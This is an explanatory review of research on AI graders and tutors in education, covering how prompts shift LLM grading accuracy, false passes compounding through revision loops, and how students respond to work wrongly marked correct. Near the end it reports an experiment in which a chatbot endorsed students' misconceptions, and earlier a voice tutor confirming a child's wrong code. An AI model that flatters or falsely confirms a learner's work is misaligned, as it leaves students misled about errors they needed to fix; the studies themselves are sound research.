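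*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prompt can matter. The study used two coding exams, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two people had independently marked every student's work. The researchers then gave 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, two versions of the same prompt. The neutral version asked the model to act as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The "strict" version asked it to act as a harsh one that gave faulty or incomplete work the lowest defensible score. It also included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

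On the 35-mark computer vision exam, the strict version made 14 of the 17 graders far less accurate. Their average error was at least 8 marks, about three times the usual gap between the two human markers. Three of them gave almost every student zero.

On the machine learning exam, the same strict wording made ten models grade worse and the other seven grade better. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 models had given too many marks on that exam. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, had averaged 9.5 marks too many out of about 65, and the strict wording brought its marks closer to the human marks. On the computer vision exam, the models had done little over-marking to correct, so the strict wording only made their grading worse.

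Asking for leniency can backfire in the same way. With the neutral prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave about 4.5 marks too few on the computer vision exam, and telling it to be lenient nearly halved its error. On the machine learning exam, the same instruction led it to give almost 8 marks too many.

The best AI graders did very well with the neutral prompt. One Gemini model had an average error of 1.64 marks on the computer vision exam, compared with a gap of 2.61 between the two human markers. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also coped better with the strict wording. Their errors usually grew, but their accuracy didn't collapse. Habibullah and colleagues found that further training on about 3,900 graded examples also made five small open-weight models almost insensitive to harsh prompts.

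These results suggest that when a teacher finds false passes, telling the grader to be stricter helps only if it was too lenient on that particular assignment, which the teacher can't know without marking some of the work by hand. The exams tested code, and the results measure average error in marks rather than the rate of false passes, so the effect on verdicts about written reasoning could be smaller or larger.

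Graders can also be too generous when the prompt lacks reference material. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution from the prompt of a cheap Gemini model, its scores on the computer vision exam went from about 1.8 marks too low to 3.3 too high. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a similar effect with proofs written by AI models. Without reference material, the grader scored the weakest proofs 1.7 points too high on average. It also over-scored proofs for problems that the AI model o3 couldn't solve well itself. This is expected, since a grader that doesn't know how to solve a problem will struggle to find where a plausible attempt went wrong.

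A reference solution doesn't always make a grader stricter. When Imran and Bulathwela ran one of their models without the mark scheme, it caught just as many hidden misconceptions but rejected more explanations that were sound.

### Evidence that some graders are too harsh

Several studies find AI graders strict rather than lenient. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared grading by OpenAI's o3-mini and by teaching assistants on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. On the last part, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed about the quality of the solution 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only 33% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but judged it more severely than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, whereas the AI judges of the bar exam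 had given credit for an unstated point.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) also describes a first prompt that could make grading too harsh by withholding credit for partly correct ideas. In physics, *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports that students with weak language skills score lower than their understanding deserves. Fluent wording might likewise earn students marks they don't deserve, but that would need a separate test.

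*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) cites earlier evidence that AI graders reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. The paper's own results fit that pattern less neatly, since GPT-5 gave 342 students an average of 7.89 marks out of 20, while teaching assistants gave them 7.35.

The table below converts these averages to percentages of full marks. The figures from Habibullah and colleagues are for the neutral prompt.

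| Grader | Work | Difference from human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Machine learning exam | +15% |
| Qwen-flash | Computer science answers | +13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer graphics exam | +3% |
| GPT-5 | Calculus exam | +3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Computer science answers | +1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Computer science answers | −6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Computer vision exam | −13% |

There is no general tendency here that a teacher could rely on. An average can also hide where the generosity falls. The line that best fits the calculus results is:

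AI mark = 0.92 × human mark + 1.12

By this line, GPT-5 would give about 3 marks to a student who got 2 from the teaching assistants, but slightly under 18 to a student who got 18. The extra marks go mostly to weak work, where they do the most harm in a revision loop. Some of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased grader, because random errors in the human marks flatten the line. Still, the pattern is a good reason to check a grader separately on flawed work, even if its average looks right.

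### Chat tutors that build on a mistake

A chat tutor often answers a question or suggests a next step without giving a formal verdict, and the student can easily take this as a sign that the work so far is fine. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by counting a mistake as missed if the tutor ignores it, accepts it or builds further reasoning on it. Asking the student to go through the steps again doesn't count as recognizing the mistake unless the question targets the actual error.

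*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) measured how often an AI tutor missed real children's mistakes. In December 2025, 23 pupils aged 9 to 13 at a German school worked on tasks in Scratch, a language in which children program by joining blocks. They shared their screens with a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and talked to it as they worked. In one exchange, the child said "yes" and the tutor confirmed that the blocks were correctly nested, although the screen showed they weren't.

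The researchers found 603 tutor turns that concerned an error.

| What the tutor did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an existing error | 371 | 61.5% |
| Identified the error | 151 | 25.0% |
| Hinted vaguely at the error | 33 | 5.5% |
| Reported an error that didn't exist | 48 | 8.0% |

Excluding imaginary errors, the tutor missed the error in 67% of turns. Each turn counted separately and one unresolved error could last for many turns, so this figure is not the chance that the tutor would miss any given mistake. In some of those turns, the tutor said something true about another part of the program. The person who did most of the labeling had also taught the classes, and the researchers have no figure for how well independent labelers agreed. Still, a few bad conversations can't explain the result, because the miss rate was at least 50% in 15 of the 23 sessions.

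The tutor had done much better in a pilot, missing the error in only 8 of 51 error-related turns (15.7%). For that pilot, one of the researchers put 24 typical errors into Scratch projects and discussed them with the tutor in a quiet room, starting each time with a neutral description of the problem. The children gave much shorter prompts, most often just "yes", and they sometimes interrupted. The researchers also had to use a newer version of the model in the classroom, so the children's way of talking may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a test in which an adult describes each mistake clearly is a poor guide to how a tutor will do with children who don't know what is wrong.

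Comparable figures are scarce. Jacobs and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 28.6% of a voice tutor's feedback to 14- and 15-year-olds was incorrect, but that figure counts all incorrect feedback, not only missed mistakes. *EduFair-Bench* compares groups of students, so it doesn't give an overall miss rate, but it suggests that the rate can depend on how the tutor's prompt describes the student. The researchers used a language model to play the student and changed one detail of the description at a time. The largest effect on mistake recognition came from changing the student's first language when a DeepSeek model was tutoring physics.

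One of the sample dialogues from that work also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a tutor has caught a mistake or accepted it. The simulated student had to name the phase of water whose properties are between those of a liquid and a gas, and suggested steam. The tutor replied "Exactly!" and then asked for the name of the state in which the two phases merge. The human annotators counted this as recognizing the mistake because the follow-up question steered the student away from steam. But a real student could reasonably have taken "Exactly!" to mean that steam was correct.

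*AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that judge tutors' replies, including whether a reply tells the student about a mistake. The paper's own judge agreed with human annotators on 72% of its labels, and GPT-5 agreed on 66%. These figures don't measure how often tutors miss mistakes. The paper's judge leaned slightly towards "yes" when people had chosen "no" or "to some extent", so an evaluation that relied on it would probably make tutors look better at catching mistakes than they are.

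## How a wrong verdict carries through repeated revisions

A student may submit the same mistake several times before fixing it, so a grader that passes 20% of flawed essays can confirm the mistakes of more than 20% of students. The share depends on how well the feedback works and on whether the grader judges the same flaw the same way each time.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real system. A student submits a flawed essay. With probability *a*, the grader passes it and the student stops. Otherwise the student gets feedback and revises, and the revision repairs the flaw with probability *r*. If the repair fails, the grader judges the revised essay afresh. The student keeps revising until the grader passes the essay, and the grader always passes a repaired essay.

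Let *P* be the chance that the student eventually leaves with the flaw. This can happen straight away, with probability *a*. Or the grader catches the flaw and the repair fails, which puts the student back at the start with the same chance *P* as before:

P = a + (1 − a)(1 − r)P

Solving for *P* gives:

P = a / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − r))

With *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Following 1,000 flawed essays through the loop shows where the extra passes come from.

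| Round | Flawed essays submitted | Wrongly passed | Caught and repaired | Caught but still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| All later rounds | | 21 | 43 | |
| Total | | 333 | 667 | |

The grader is just as accurate in round 3 as in round 1. But each failed repair gives it another chance to miss the flaw, and the loop ends the first time it wrongly marks the work correct.

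The revision loop is still worth having because it repairs 667 of the 1,000 flawed essays. With one check and no revision, all 1,000 would stay flawed, although 800 of the students would know it. But the loop also raises the number of students wrongly told their work is correct from 200 to 333.

Better feedback reduces the share of students who leave with the flaw, even if the grader stays the same. If 80% of revisions repaired the flaw, 24% of students would leave with it, compared with 56% if only 20% of revisions did.

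### When the grader repeats its judgement

Now suppose the grader always gives the same verdict on the flaw in a given essay. It passes 200 of the 1,000 essays in the first round and catches the flaw in the other 800 in every round until the students fix it. However many rounds there are, 20% of students leave with the flaw.

Most graders probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that, of the 1,000 flaws, the grader always passes 100, never passes 600, and passes the other 300 one time in three. A single check still passes 200. In the loop, the grader eventually passes half of the 300 as well as the 100 it always passes, so 250 students finish with a flaw. As long as feedback works equally well on every flaw, any such mixture leaves between 20% and one third of students with a flaw.

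Studies that grade the same text repeatedly suggest that graders mostly repeat their judgments. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Particular models consistently overrating or underrating particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variation in scores, while models changing their scores between runs accounted for 7.8%. Sunkavalli concludes that repeating the grading "sharpens a biased estimate". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) explains that averaging several runs reduces a grader's random errors but not its systematic ones.

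Pass/fail decisions on whole exams can be very stable. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model marked 435 geometry scripts four times. Only 23 scripts passed in some runs and failed in others, and their average score was 19.88 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20. A single verdict on a short essay may well be less stable, because an exam total adds up many small decisions.

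*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a mixture much like the one in the invented example. Two small OpenAI models repeatedly judged which of two answers was better, and their choices flipped about 14% of the time on average. The choices never flipped on roughly a third of the 29 tasks, but they flipped about half the time on a few.

All these studies regraded identical text, but students in a revision loop change theirs. A student who misunderstands the feedback may rewrite a paragraph and keep the mistake. Even a grader that always gives identical text the same grade might grade the new wording differently, so a real loop is probably closer to the one-third result than these studies suggest.

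### Why late passes deserve less trust

In the simple model, one in six of the "correct" verdicts on resubmitted essays is wrong (80 of 480 in round 2). The share stays the same in every later round because all students have the same chance of repairing the flaw. In a real class, students who can use the feedback tend to fix their essays and leave early, so later rounds contain a larger share of students for whom the feedback isn't working. If only one in ten of those students' revisions succeeded, 64% of their "correct" verdicts would be wrong.

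AI-written solutions show this pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics problems repeatedly, and an automatic checker decided which solutions to accept. Human experts then examined a sample of the accepted solutions.

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that experts judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

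*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives the likely reason for a similar result with computer code. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes are more likely on the hard tasks that remain. Unlike these models, students get feedback between attempts, which should help. But a "correct" verdict on a fifth draft still deserves more suspicion than one on a second.

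A second AI grader may not catch a wrong verdict. Rao and colleagues also had two other language models recheck the accepted solutions. For problems that took five to eight attempts, one model judged 24% of the accepted solutions wrong and the other 13%, while experts judged 49% wrong.

### Resubmissions at Purdue

Lee and colleagues counted 1,042 uses of the Purdue physics system, of which 209 (20%) involved more than one submission. These 209 averaged 2.8 submissions, with a maximum of 14. The model marked 42.8% of the first essays in these uses correct and 71.6% of the last ones.

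Lee and colleagues see this rise as a sign of learning, and some of it probably is. In one exchange they published, a student adds the missing points one by one as the feedback raises them. But the same model gave the feedback and judged the revisions. If the feedback tells a student to think about direction, the model will probably accept a revision that adds a phrase about direction, whether or not the student knows why the force points that way.

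Random verdicts could also produce most of the rise if students tend to stop after a "correct" verdict. Suppose 100 students each submit an essay twice without improving it, and the grader marks 43% of essays correct by chance. After the second submission, 43 students have a "correct" verdict. If the other 57 resubmit once more, about 25 of them are marked correct, so 68% of the class ends with a "correct" verdict.

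The verdicts at Purdue weren't purely random, as the changes from one submission to the next show.

| Verdict on one version | Next version marked correct | Next version marked as an error |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 68% | 32% |
| direction | 53% | 47% |
| position-direction | 38% | 63% |
| position | 35% | 65% |

An essay that the model had just passed was much more likely to pass again. If the verdicts were random, every row would be about the same, so the verdicts depended on something that persisted from draft to draft. That could be sound physics or a flaw that the model kept missing.

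The top row also shows how unstable a "correct" verdict was. The percentages imply that students revised and resubmitted about 128 essays that the model had marked correct, and that it marked 41 of the new versions as errors. There are three plausible explanations:

- The student made a sound essay worse, perhaps in response to the general warnings that come with a "correct" verdict.
- The essay was no better or worse than before, but the model judged the new wording differently.
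- The first verdict was a false pass, and the model caught the flaw the second time.

The published figures can't separate random variation in the model's verdicts from real changes in the essays. Running the same essays through the model several times would measure the random variation, and having people mark both versions without seeing the verdicts would show which essays had really changed.

Because the Purdue model received only the latest version, it couldn't check whether a student had fixed the problem it had just pointed out. Lee and colleagues plan to add a memory, mainly so that students need fewer rounds. That could help, but it could also make the model repeat an earlier mistake. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that marks changed considerably when a grader was shown how it had marked other submissions. In one comparison, the agreement between marks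 given with and without that history was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect.

### Checking improvement against something else

The students' quiz answers are a more independent check than the model's verdicts. Lee and colleagues followed 35 students whose first essay got a "direction" verdict. Of the 19 whose next and final verdict was "correct", 17 (89%) answered the quiz question correctly. With so few students, the true rate could be from about two thirds to nearly 100%.

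The other 16 students did just as well, with 15 right answers. More than 90% of the whole class also got the question right, so the quiz result can't show whether a "correct" verdict meant much. Lee and colleagues report that every student in this group whose last verdict was still an error answered correctly, so the three who answered wrongly had all finished on "correct". Three students are far too few to suggest that the verdict misled people in general, but their final verdicts may well have been false passes at the end of a revision loop.

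Human marks on every draft would be a better check. *PyEvalAI* (Wandel, Stotko and colleagues, 2025) reports such marks from a study of 20 volunteers preparing for a numerical mathematics exam. Students had up to three attempts at each exercise, and their AI marks rose by 25–30% between the second-last attempt and the last. Tutors re-marked all 277 solutions. The AI's average mark was within 0.14% of theirs, so general leniency probably doesn't explain the gain. Individual marks were much less reliable, and the AI sometimes gave full marks to incomplete work.

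### A chain of classifiers

Some systems compare a student's drafts directly. In *eRevise+RF*, Liu, Litman and colleagues (2025) tested one such system with 406 American students in grades 4 to 8. The students read an article about either fighting poverty in a Kenyan village or space exploration, then wrote three drafts of an essay about its argument.

After the first draft, the program counts how many topics and specific details from the article the student has used. It then asks for more evidence, more detail or more explanation. After the second draft, it picks out the sentences that the student has changed and passes them through three classifiers:

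1. The first separates changes of meaning from surface edits such as spelling corrections.
2. The second labels each change of meaning as evidence or reasoning.
3. The third judges whether the change was successful.

The program uses these labels, along with the new counts, to choose one of ten messages written by experts. The student then writes the final draft.

Liu and colleagues had trained annotators judge 1,024 revisions from the essays about Kenya, which they compared with the third classifier's verdicts.

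| Annotators' judgement | Classifier: unsuccessful | Classifier: successful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 100 | 358 |
| Successful | 67 | 499 |

The classifier passed 358 of the 458 unsuccessful revisions, a false-pass rate of 78%. Its false-fail rate was 12%. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.70, slightly below the 0.71 that a program would score by calling every revision successful. They call the classifiers "reasonably effective", but note that most of the errors fall on unsuccessful revisions, so the system may give students incorrect feedback.

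The success verdict matters most for students who received the prompt to explain their evidence, about half of those writing about Kenya (87 of 172). If the program detects no reasoning among their changes, or detects an unsuccessful attempt, it displays a message that they seem to have focused on something else. Otherwise, it displays a message that they followed the suggestion, along with "Great job!" Students therefore get praise whenever the classifiers fail to detect a problem.

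Errors by successive classifiers can also combine. Suppose the program prompts a student to explain their evidence, but the student only adds an irrelevant fact. The second classifier mislabels 43% of evidence as reasoning, and the third passes 78% of unsuccessful revisions. If these errors are independent, the irrelevant fact has about a one-in-three chance (0.43 × 0.78) of counting as a successful explanation.

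Students usually change several sentences, which gives the program more chances to detect a failure. If a student makes three unsuccessful attempts at reasoning and one "unsuccessful" label is enough to trigger the critical message, the chance of wrongly getting praise falls from 78% to about 48%. This again assumes that errors are independent, but a classifier that misjudges one weak explanation may well misjudge the next.

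The essays did improve in other ways. The annotators found that the average number of topics used as evidence rose from 2.20 in the first draft to 2.79 in the second and 2.93 in the third. The program's counts were too high throughout but rose by about the same amount. There was no control group, so some of the gain may have come simply from writing more drafts. The counts also provide little evidence about explanation, where the success classifier's mistakes would do harm.

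### When the verdict enters a student's record

A false pass can outlast the assignment if the system keeps a record of what each student knows. *DeepTutor* (2026) describes a tutor that updates a profile of the student after every session and uses it to write later questions. *IntelliCode* (2025) describes a tutor that keeps a mastery score between 0 and 1. Before adjustments for things like difficulty and hints, a correct answer closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the score and 1, and a wrong answer removes a fixed fraction of the score.

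Suppose both fractions are 0.2 and a student's score is 0.4. A correct verdict on a flawed answer would lower the score to 0.32, but a false pass raises it to 0.52. Each later update shrinks this 0.20 difference by a fifth, so after five more updates it is about 0.07. One random false pass fades fairly quickly, but a grader that passes the same flaw every time will keep raising the score. Consistent errors therefore do more damage to a long-term record, even though consistency limits the damage within one revision loop.

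A high score may also lead the tutor to stop setting questions on the topic, which removes the chance to correct the error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, identifies a lack of checks when tutors update a student's record. A tutor that deletes a misconception from the record without confirming that the student has overcome it will "record success where there is none".

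*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulated how grading errors affect later tasks. Each of 10,000 artificial learners worked through 100 tasks. The grader's verdicts updated an estimate of the learner's ability, which set the difficulty of the next task. For a fifth of the learners, the grader wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers. These learners got easier tasks and finished with an average ability of 0.884, compared with 0.922 for the rest. With a better method of estimating ability, they still got easier tasks but fell behind only when the error rate reached about 15%.

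The simulation covered only false fails, but similar reasoning applies to false passes. Suppose a tutor aims for tasks that a student gets right 70% of the time, and its grader passes 20% of wrong answers. If the student's true success rate is *s*, the measured rate is *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), which reaches 70% when *s* is 62.5%. The tutor would settle on tasks that were too hard for the student. A rate of 20% is realistic for a weak grader. When Kamalov and colleagues gave 20 wrong answers to three small language models, one passed none and another passed 30%.

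A wrong record does less harm if the tutor makes little use of it. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) gave five small AI tutors a deliberately wrong diagnosis of a simulated student's misconception, across 530 dialogues. It found no clear effect on how often the student recovered, perhaps because the tutors made little use of the diagnosis. But the tutors still had information that the student had made a mistake, whereas a false pass records that there is nothing to fix.

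## What students do when wrong work is marked correct

In the model of the revision loop, students stop working once the grader passes an essay. Real students might still find their mistakes if they reread their work, compare it with a model answer or doubt the verdict. Two studies, one of short code explanations and one of science essays, recorded what students did after a false pass. In both, most of the mistakes remained.

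### An experiment with fixed verdicts

Earlier laboratory studies found that inaccurate feedback slows learning on simple tasks, such as matching samples. Li and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an AI grader misjudges free writing, and whether false passes and false fails do different kinds of harm. In November 2021 they recruited volunteers from the programming course described earlier. They interviewed 30 students over Zoom and collected 40 online surveys, then excluded one interview and four surveys for reasons such as failed attention checks.

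Interviewees and survey participants went through the same steps:

1. The student read a short piece of Python code and explained in plain English what it did. Interviewees did this for eight pieces of code and survey participants for six.
2. After each answer, the screen showed a verdict, some model answers and a diagram of the code. The student read as much as they liked and clicked "Next", with no second attempt.
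3. The student then explained altered versions of the same pieces of code, without feedback. Most alterations reversed an operator, so that "<" became ">", for example. Each right answer earned 25 cents.

With so few questions, some students would never have seen a grading error, so the researchers set the verdicts on four questions in advance. The program marked every answer to two of these questions correct and every answer to the other two wrong. The course's usual grader, which was about 87% accurate, graded the remaining questions. Students learned about the preset verdicts only at the end.

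The program showed the model answers whatever the verdict, so students whose wrong answers it marked correct saw the same help as students whose wrong answers it rejected. Any harm therefore came from being told a wrong answer was correct, not from a missing explanation. The harm could well be greater in a system that also withholds targeted feedback after a pass.

### Results on the altered questions

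The table gives the predicted chance that a student answered the altered question correctly, depending on what had happened the first time.

| First answer and verdict | Interviews | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong, marked correct (false pass) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right, marked correct | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right, marked wrong (false fail) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

These predictions come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between students and between questions. The unadjusted results look similar. In the interviews, students got 28% of the altered questions right after a false pass and 37% after a deserved rejection. In the surveys, the figures were 10% and 32%.

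Even students whose wrong answers the program had rejected usually failed the altered question. A model answer therefore helped little when the program rejected a wrong answer, and even less when it marked one correct.

When students failed an altered question after a false pass, 60% of their answers repeated the original mistake or added to it. Another 26% were better than the earlier answer but still flawed. The remaining 14% would have been right for the original code, so these students may have memorized a model answer without noticing that the code had changed.

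### Why the mistakes went unnoticed

Students spent less time on the feedback after a false pass than after a deserved rejection, about 20% less in the interviews and 32% less in the surveys. Survey participants spent little time on it in either case, with a median of 6.8 seconds after a false pass and 8.8 after a deserved rejection. One interviewee, who usually skipped the model answers after a pass, said that without them the reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right." Reading time seemed to matter only because it helped students notice the mistake, since Li and colleagues found no separate link between time and later success.

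But students also resisted the idea that they were wrong once the program had marked their work correct, even if they spent just as long on the feedback. Interviewees with a wrong answer recognized that it was wrong 73% of the time when the program had rejected it and 37% of the time when the program had passed it. Many read the model answers and still agreed with the false pass, often because their own answer looked "similar". Some had misunderstood the code, while others had understood it but written something too vague to meet the course's standards.

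The equivalent figures from the surveys were 75% and 20%, but they probably exaggerate the difference. Survey participants could press a button to report a grading mistake, and the researchers assumed that anyone who didn't press it agreed with the verdict. A student who ignored the button was therefore counted as recognizing the error if the grader had rightly rejected the work, and as missing it if the grader had wrongly accepted the work. The interviewers asked every student directly, so their figures are better evidence.

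Among students who wrongly believed their answer was right, those given a false pass did worse on the altered question than those whose answer the program had rejected. A plausible reason is that even students who dispute a rejection will look at the model answers to see what would have been accepted.

Students who noticed that their wrong answer had been marked correct did about as well later as students whose wrong answer had been marked wrong. Noticing the mistake seems to have removed most of the harm, so Li and colleagues suggest that graders explain in detail why an answer passed.

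### False fails and stronger students

False fails made no clear difference in the interviews. In the surveys, they cut the chance of later success from 67.0% to 36.3%, a bigger drop in percentage points than false passes caused. The survey estimate is based on only 19 false fails, so it is very uncertain.

False passes and false fails also harmed students in different ways. Across both settings, students failed 23 altered questions after a false fail, but 22 of their answers showed that they understood the code. Most had reworded a good answer and made it vaguer. One interviewee concluded from the model answers that the words "from list x" were unnecessary, although the course required that detail. The advice to reduce false passes first therefore depends on valuing understanding more than marks.

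Li and colleagues suspect that interviewees avoided this harm because they had to explain their thinking aloud. That seems reasonable, but the interviews also differed from the surveys in other ways. For example, the interviews lasted 80 minutes on average, while the median survey took 23 minutes.

The researchers found no sign that errors hurt weaker students most, although they had expected this. In the surveys, the predicted chance of success after a false pass fell from 45% to 19% for students who expected an A in the course, and from 24% to 11% for other students. The drop in percentage points was larger for the stronger students, but both groups' chances fell by more than half. The interviews showed no significant difference between the groups.

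Stronger students were worse at noticing false passes in the surveys (they caught 18%, compared with 28% for other students), perhaps because they were more confident in their answers. Noticing may not help much if a student is far behind. One interviewee got every question wrong and said of the model answers, "they're not what I put, so yeah."

### Limits of the experiment

The researchers couldn't control which students answered wrongly, and those students may have differed from one another in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. Also, if the same two questions were set to be marked correct for everyone, every wrong answer to them was a false pass. The comparison with deserved rejections would then rely heavily on other questions, which may have been easier or harder to learn from.

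The sample was small and came from one course, and about 68% of participants expected an A. The altered questions followed in the same session, so it is unknown whether the harm lasted a week. The questions also tested a narrow skill, and a student could answer them correctly without a deep understanding of programming.

The study's design may have made the harm look smaller than it would be in a revision loop. On the course's real homework, students could retry a rejected answer as often as they liked, but in the study they were only shown a model answer. The fixed verdicts also marked every wrong answer correct, however bad it was. The wrong answers that a real grader passes mostly resemble good ones, so students may find those mistakes harder to see.

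The experiment is good evidence that a false pass can harm learning, because the effect appeared in both settings and the interviews show how it happened. It is much weaker evidence of how large the harm would be in other courses.

### Revising science essays after a false pass

Dey and colleagues compared the first and revised drafts of 60 of the eighth-graders who had written about roller coasters, 20 from each of three teachers' classes. They went sentence by sentence and recorded which of the six physics ideas each change concerned, so they could check whether students had acted on each of PyrEval's 91 errors.

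The students were willing to revise, and 58 of the 60 changed something. What they changed depended heavily on the chart. (The first row below follows from the totals that Dey and colleagues report.)

| Idea in the first draft | Chart | Cases | Student revised that idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Missing | 81 | 58 (72%) |
| Present | Missing (false fail) | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Absent | Present (false pass) | 67 | 15 (22%) |

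Here, "acting on a false pass" means revising an idea that already had a green check mark. A student could do this without realizing the chart was wrong, for example by expanding a point that seemed thin. The count also doesn't show whether the revised idea was correct.

Dey and colleagues compare the 22% with the 92%. After adjusting for each student's teacher and first-draft score, they report that the odds of acting on a false pass were 99% lower than the odds of acting on a false fail, although their coefficient works out at 97%. The difference is striking, but the comparison is a little unfair because a student who has already explained an idea can easily explain it again, while a student who left it out may not know it.

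The 72% is a better comparison because the idea was missing in both cases and only the chart differed. Students dealt with nearly three quarters of the gaps that the chart showed and less than a quarter of those it did not show. The essays may explain part of this difference, since PyrEval probably gave false passes to sentences that came close to the right idea, and students had less obvious reason to change those.

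The eighth-graders knew that the feedback might be wrong, and their teachers had asked them to look at the column of reliability estimates, but they still corrected few false passes. Unlike the programming students, they had no model answer to compare with their own work, so a student who doubted a check mark had little basis for deciding whether it was wrong.

The study doesn't show that these missed revisions reduced learning. Of the 60 students, 43 received at least one false pass, and 34 of those took the same 11-mark physics test before and after the unit. Students who left more false passes unrevised tended to score lower on the second test, but the link was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). With 34 students, only a strong link would have shown up. Repeating the test and doing other activities on the topic in between could also have hidden an effect of the essays.

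### What students believe about grader errors

Students have little reason to check work that was marked correct if they think graders err only by marking correct work wrong. Hsu and colleagues asked 70 students in the programming course to estimate how reliable the grader was, and compared the average estimates with its actual performance.

| | Students' average estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
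| Chance that a "correct" verdict is right | 85% | 76% |
| Chance that an "incorrect" verdict is right | 55% | 94% |
| Chance that the grader rejects a right answer | 48% | 10% |
| Chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer | 17% | 15% |

Students trusted "correct" verdicts somewhat too much and "incorrect" verdicts far too little. They thought "incorrect" verdicts were barely more accurate than chance, but these were the more reliable of the two. About 90% believed that the grader failed correct work more often than it passed wrong work, although the opposite was true.

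Students' average estimate of the false-pass rate looks accurate, but 15 students put the rate at zero. The question also drew attention to an error that most interviewees had never thought about, so the estimates are probably a poor measure of how wary students were while doing their homework.

Seven of the 22 interviewees based their view of false fails on several they thought they had received themselves, and seven based it on other students' complaints. Both sources are unreliable, because students can't always tell an unfair rejection from a fair one, and people who are satisfied with a verdict rarely post about it.

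When the interviewer brought up false passes, half of the interviewees correctly suggested that an answer could contain the right keywords and still have the wrong meaning. Four couldn't think of any cause, and two blamed technical faults. The interviewees worried mainly about fairness. Thirteen objected that students who didn't know the material would get credit for it, while only six mentioned that a false pass could mislead the student who received it.

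Students still complain mostly about strictness when a language model does the grading. Orgill and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the same type of question and asked students about their experiences. Of the 97 who answered, 27 complained that the grader was too strict. One student called it too lenient when asked about positive experiences. Students who had read about the grader's accuracy rated it more accurate than other students did, but scored no better on a short test.

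### Experiments with language models

The graders in both main studies were simpler than today's language models. The programming course's grader, for example, based its verdicts only on individual words and pairs of neighbouring words. Newer graders should produce fewer false passes, but a student who sees "correct" has much the same reason to stop reading, whatever program produced it. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its verdict, which could make a false pass more convincing, or expose it if the explanation plainly doesn't fit the student's answer.

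No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what students learn after a language model wrongly passes their work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, still relies on the 2023 experiment for its claim that such errors do harm. Orgill and colleagues leave effects on learning to future research. However, several recent experiments tested related errors, and in most of them students rarely noticed the errors.

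In the closest study to this situation, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to fix two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. They worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed any misconceptions they expressed, and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Quizzes before and after each task showed that students gave up fewer misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot. They also did worse at fixing the program. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots, and students rated both as equally helpful.

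Like a false pass, the agreeable chatbot confirmed a wrong idea the student already held. But it also gave advice based on that idea, so students missed a correction and lost time following bad suggestions. A grader that marks the work correct without giving advice might do less damage. The experiment was also very small and tested students immediately.

When the wrong idea comes from the chatbot, students seem to do no better at catching it. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a statistics tutor's answers. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even with an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reports. Those who saw errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right,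 while those who saw none got 60–66%. Learners who knew less about the subject had larger drops, unlike the weaker programming students in 2023. A beginner may have no basis for doubting a false statement about a new topic, while a false pass is most persuasive to someone who is already confident.

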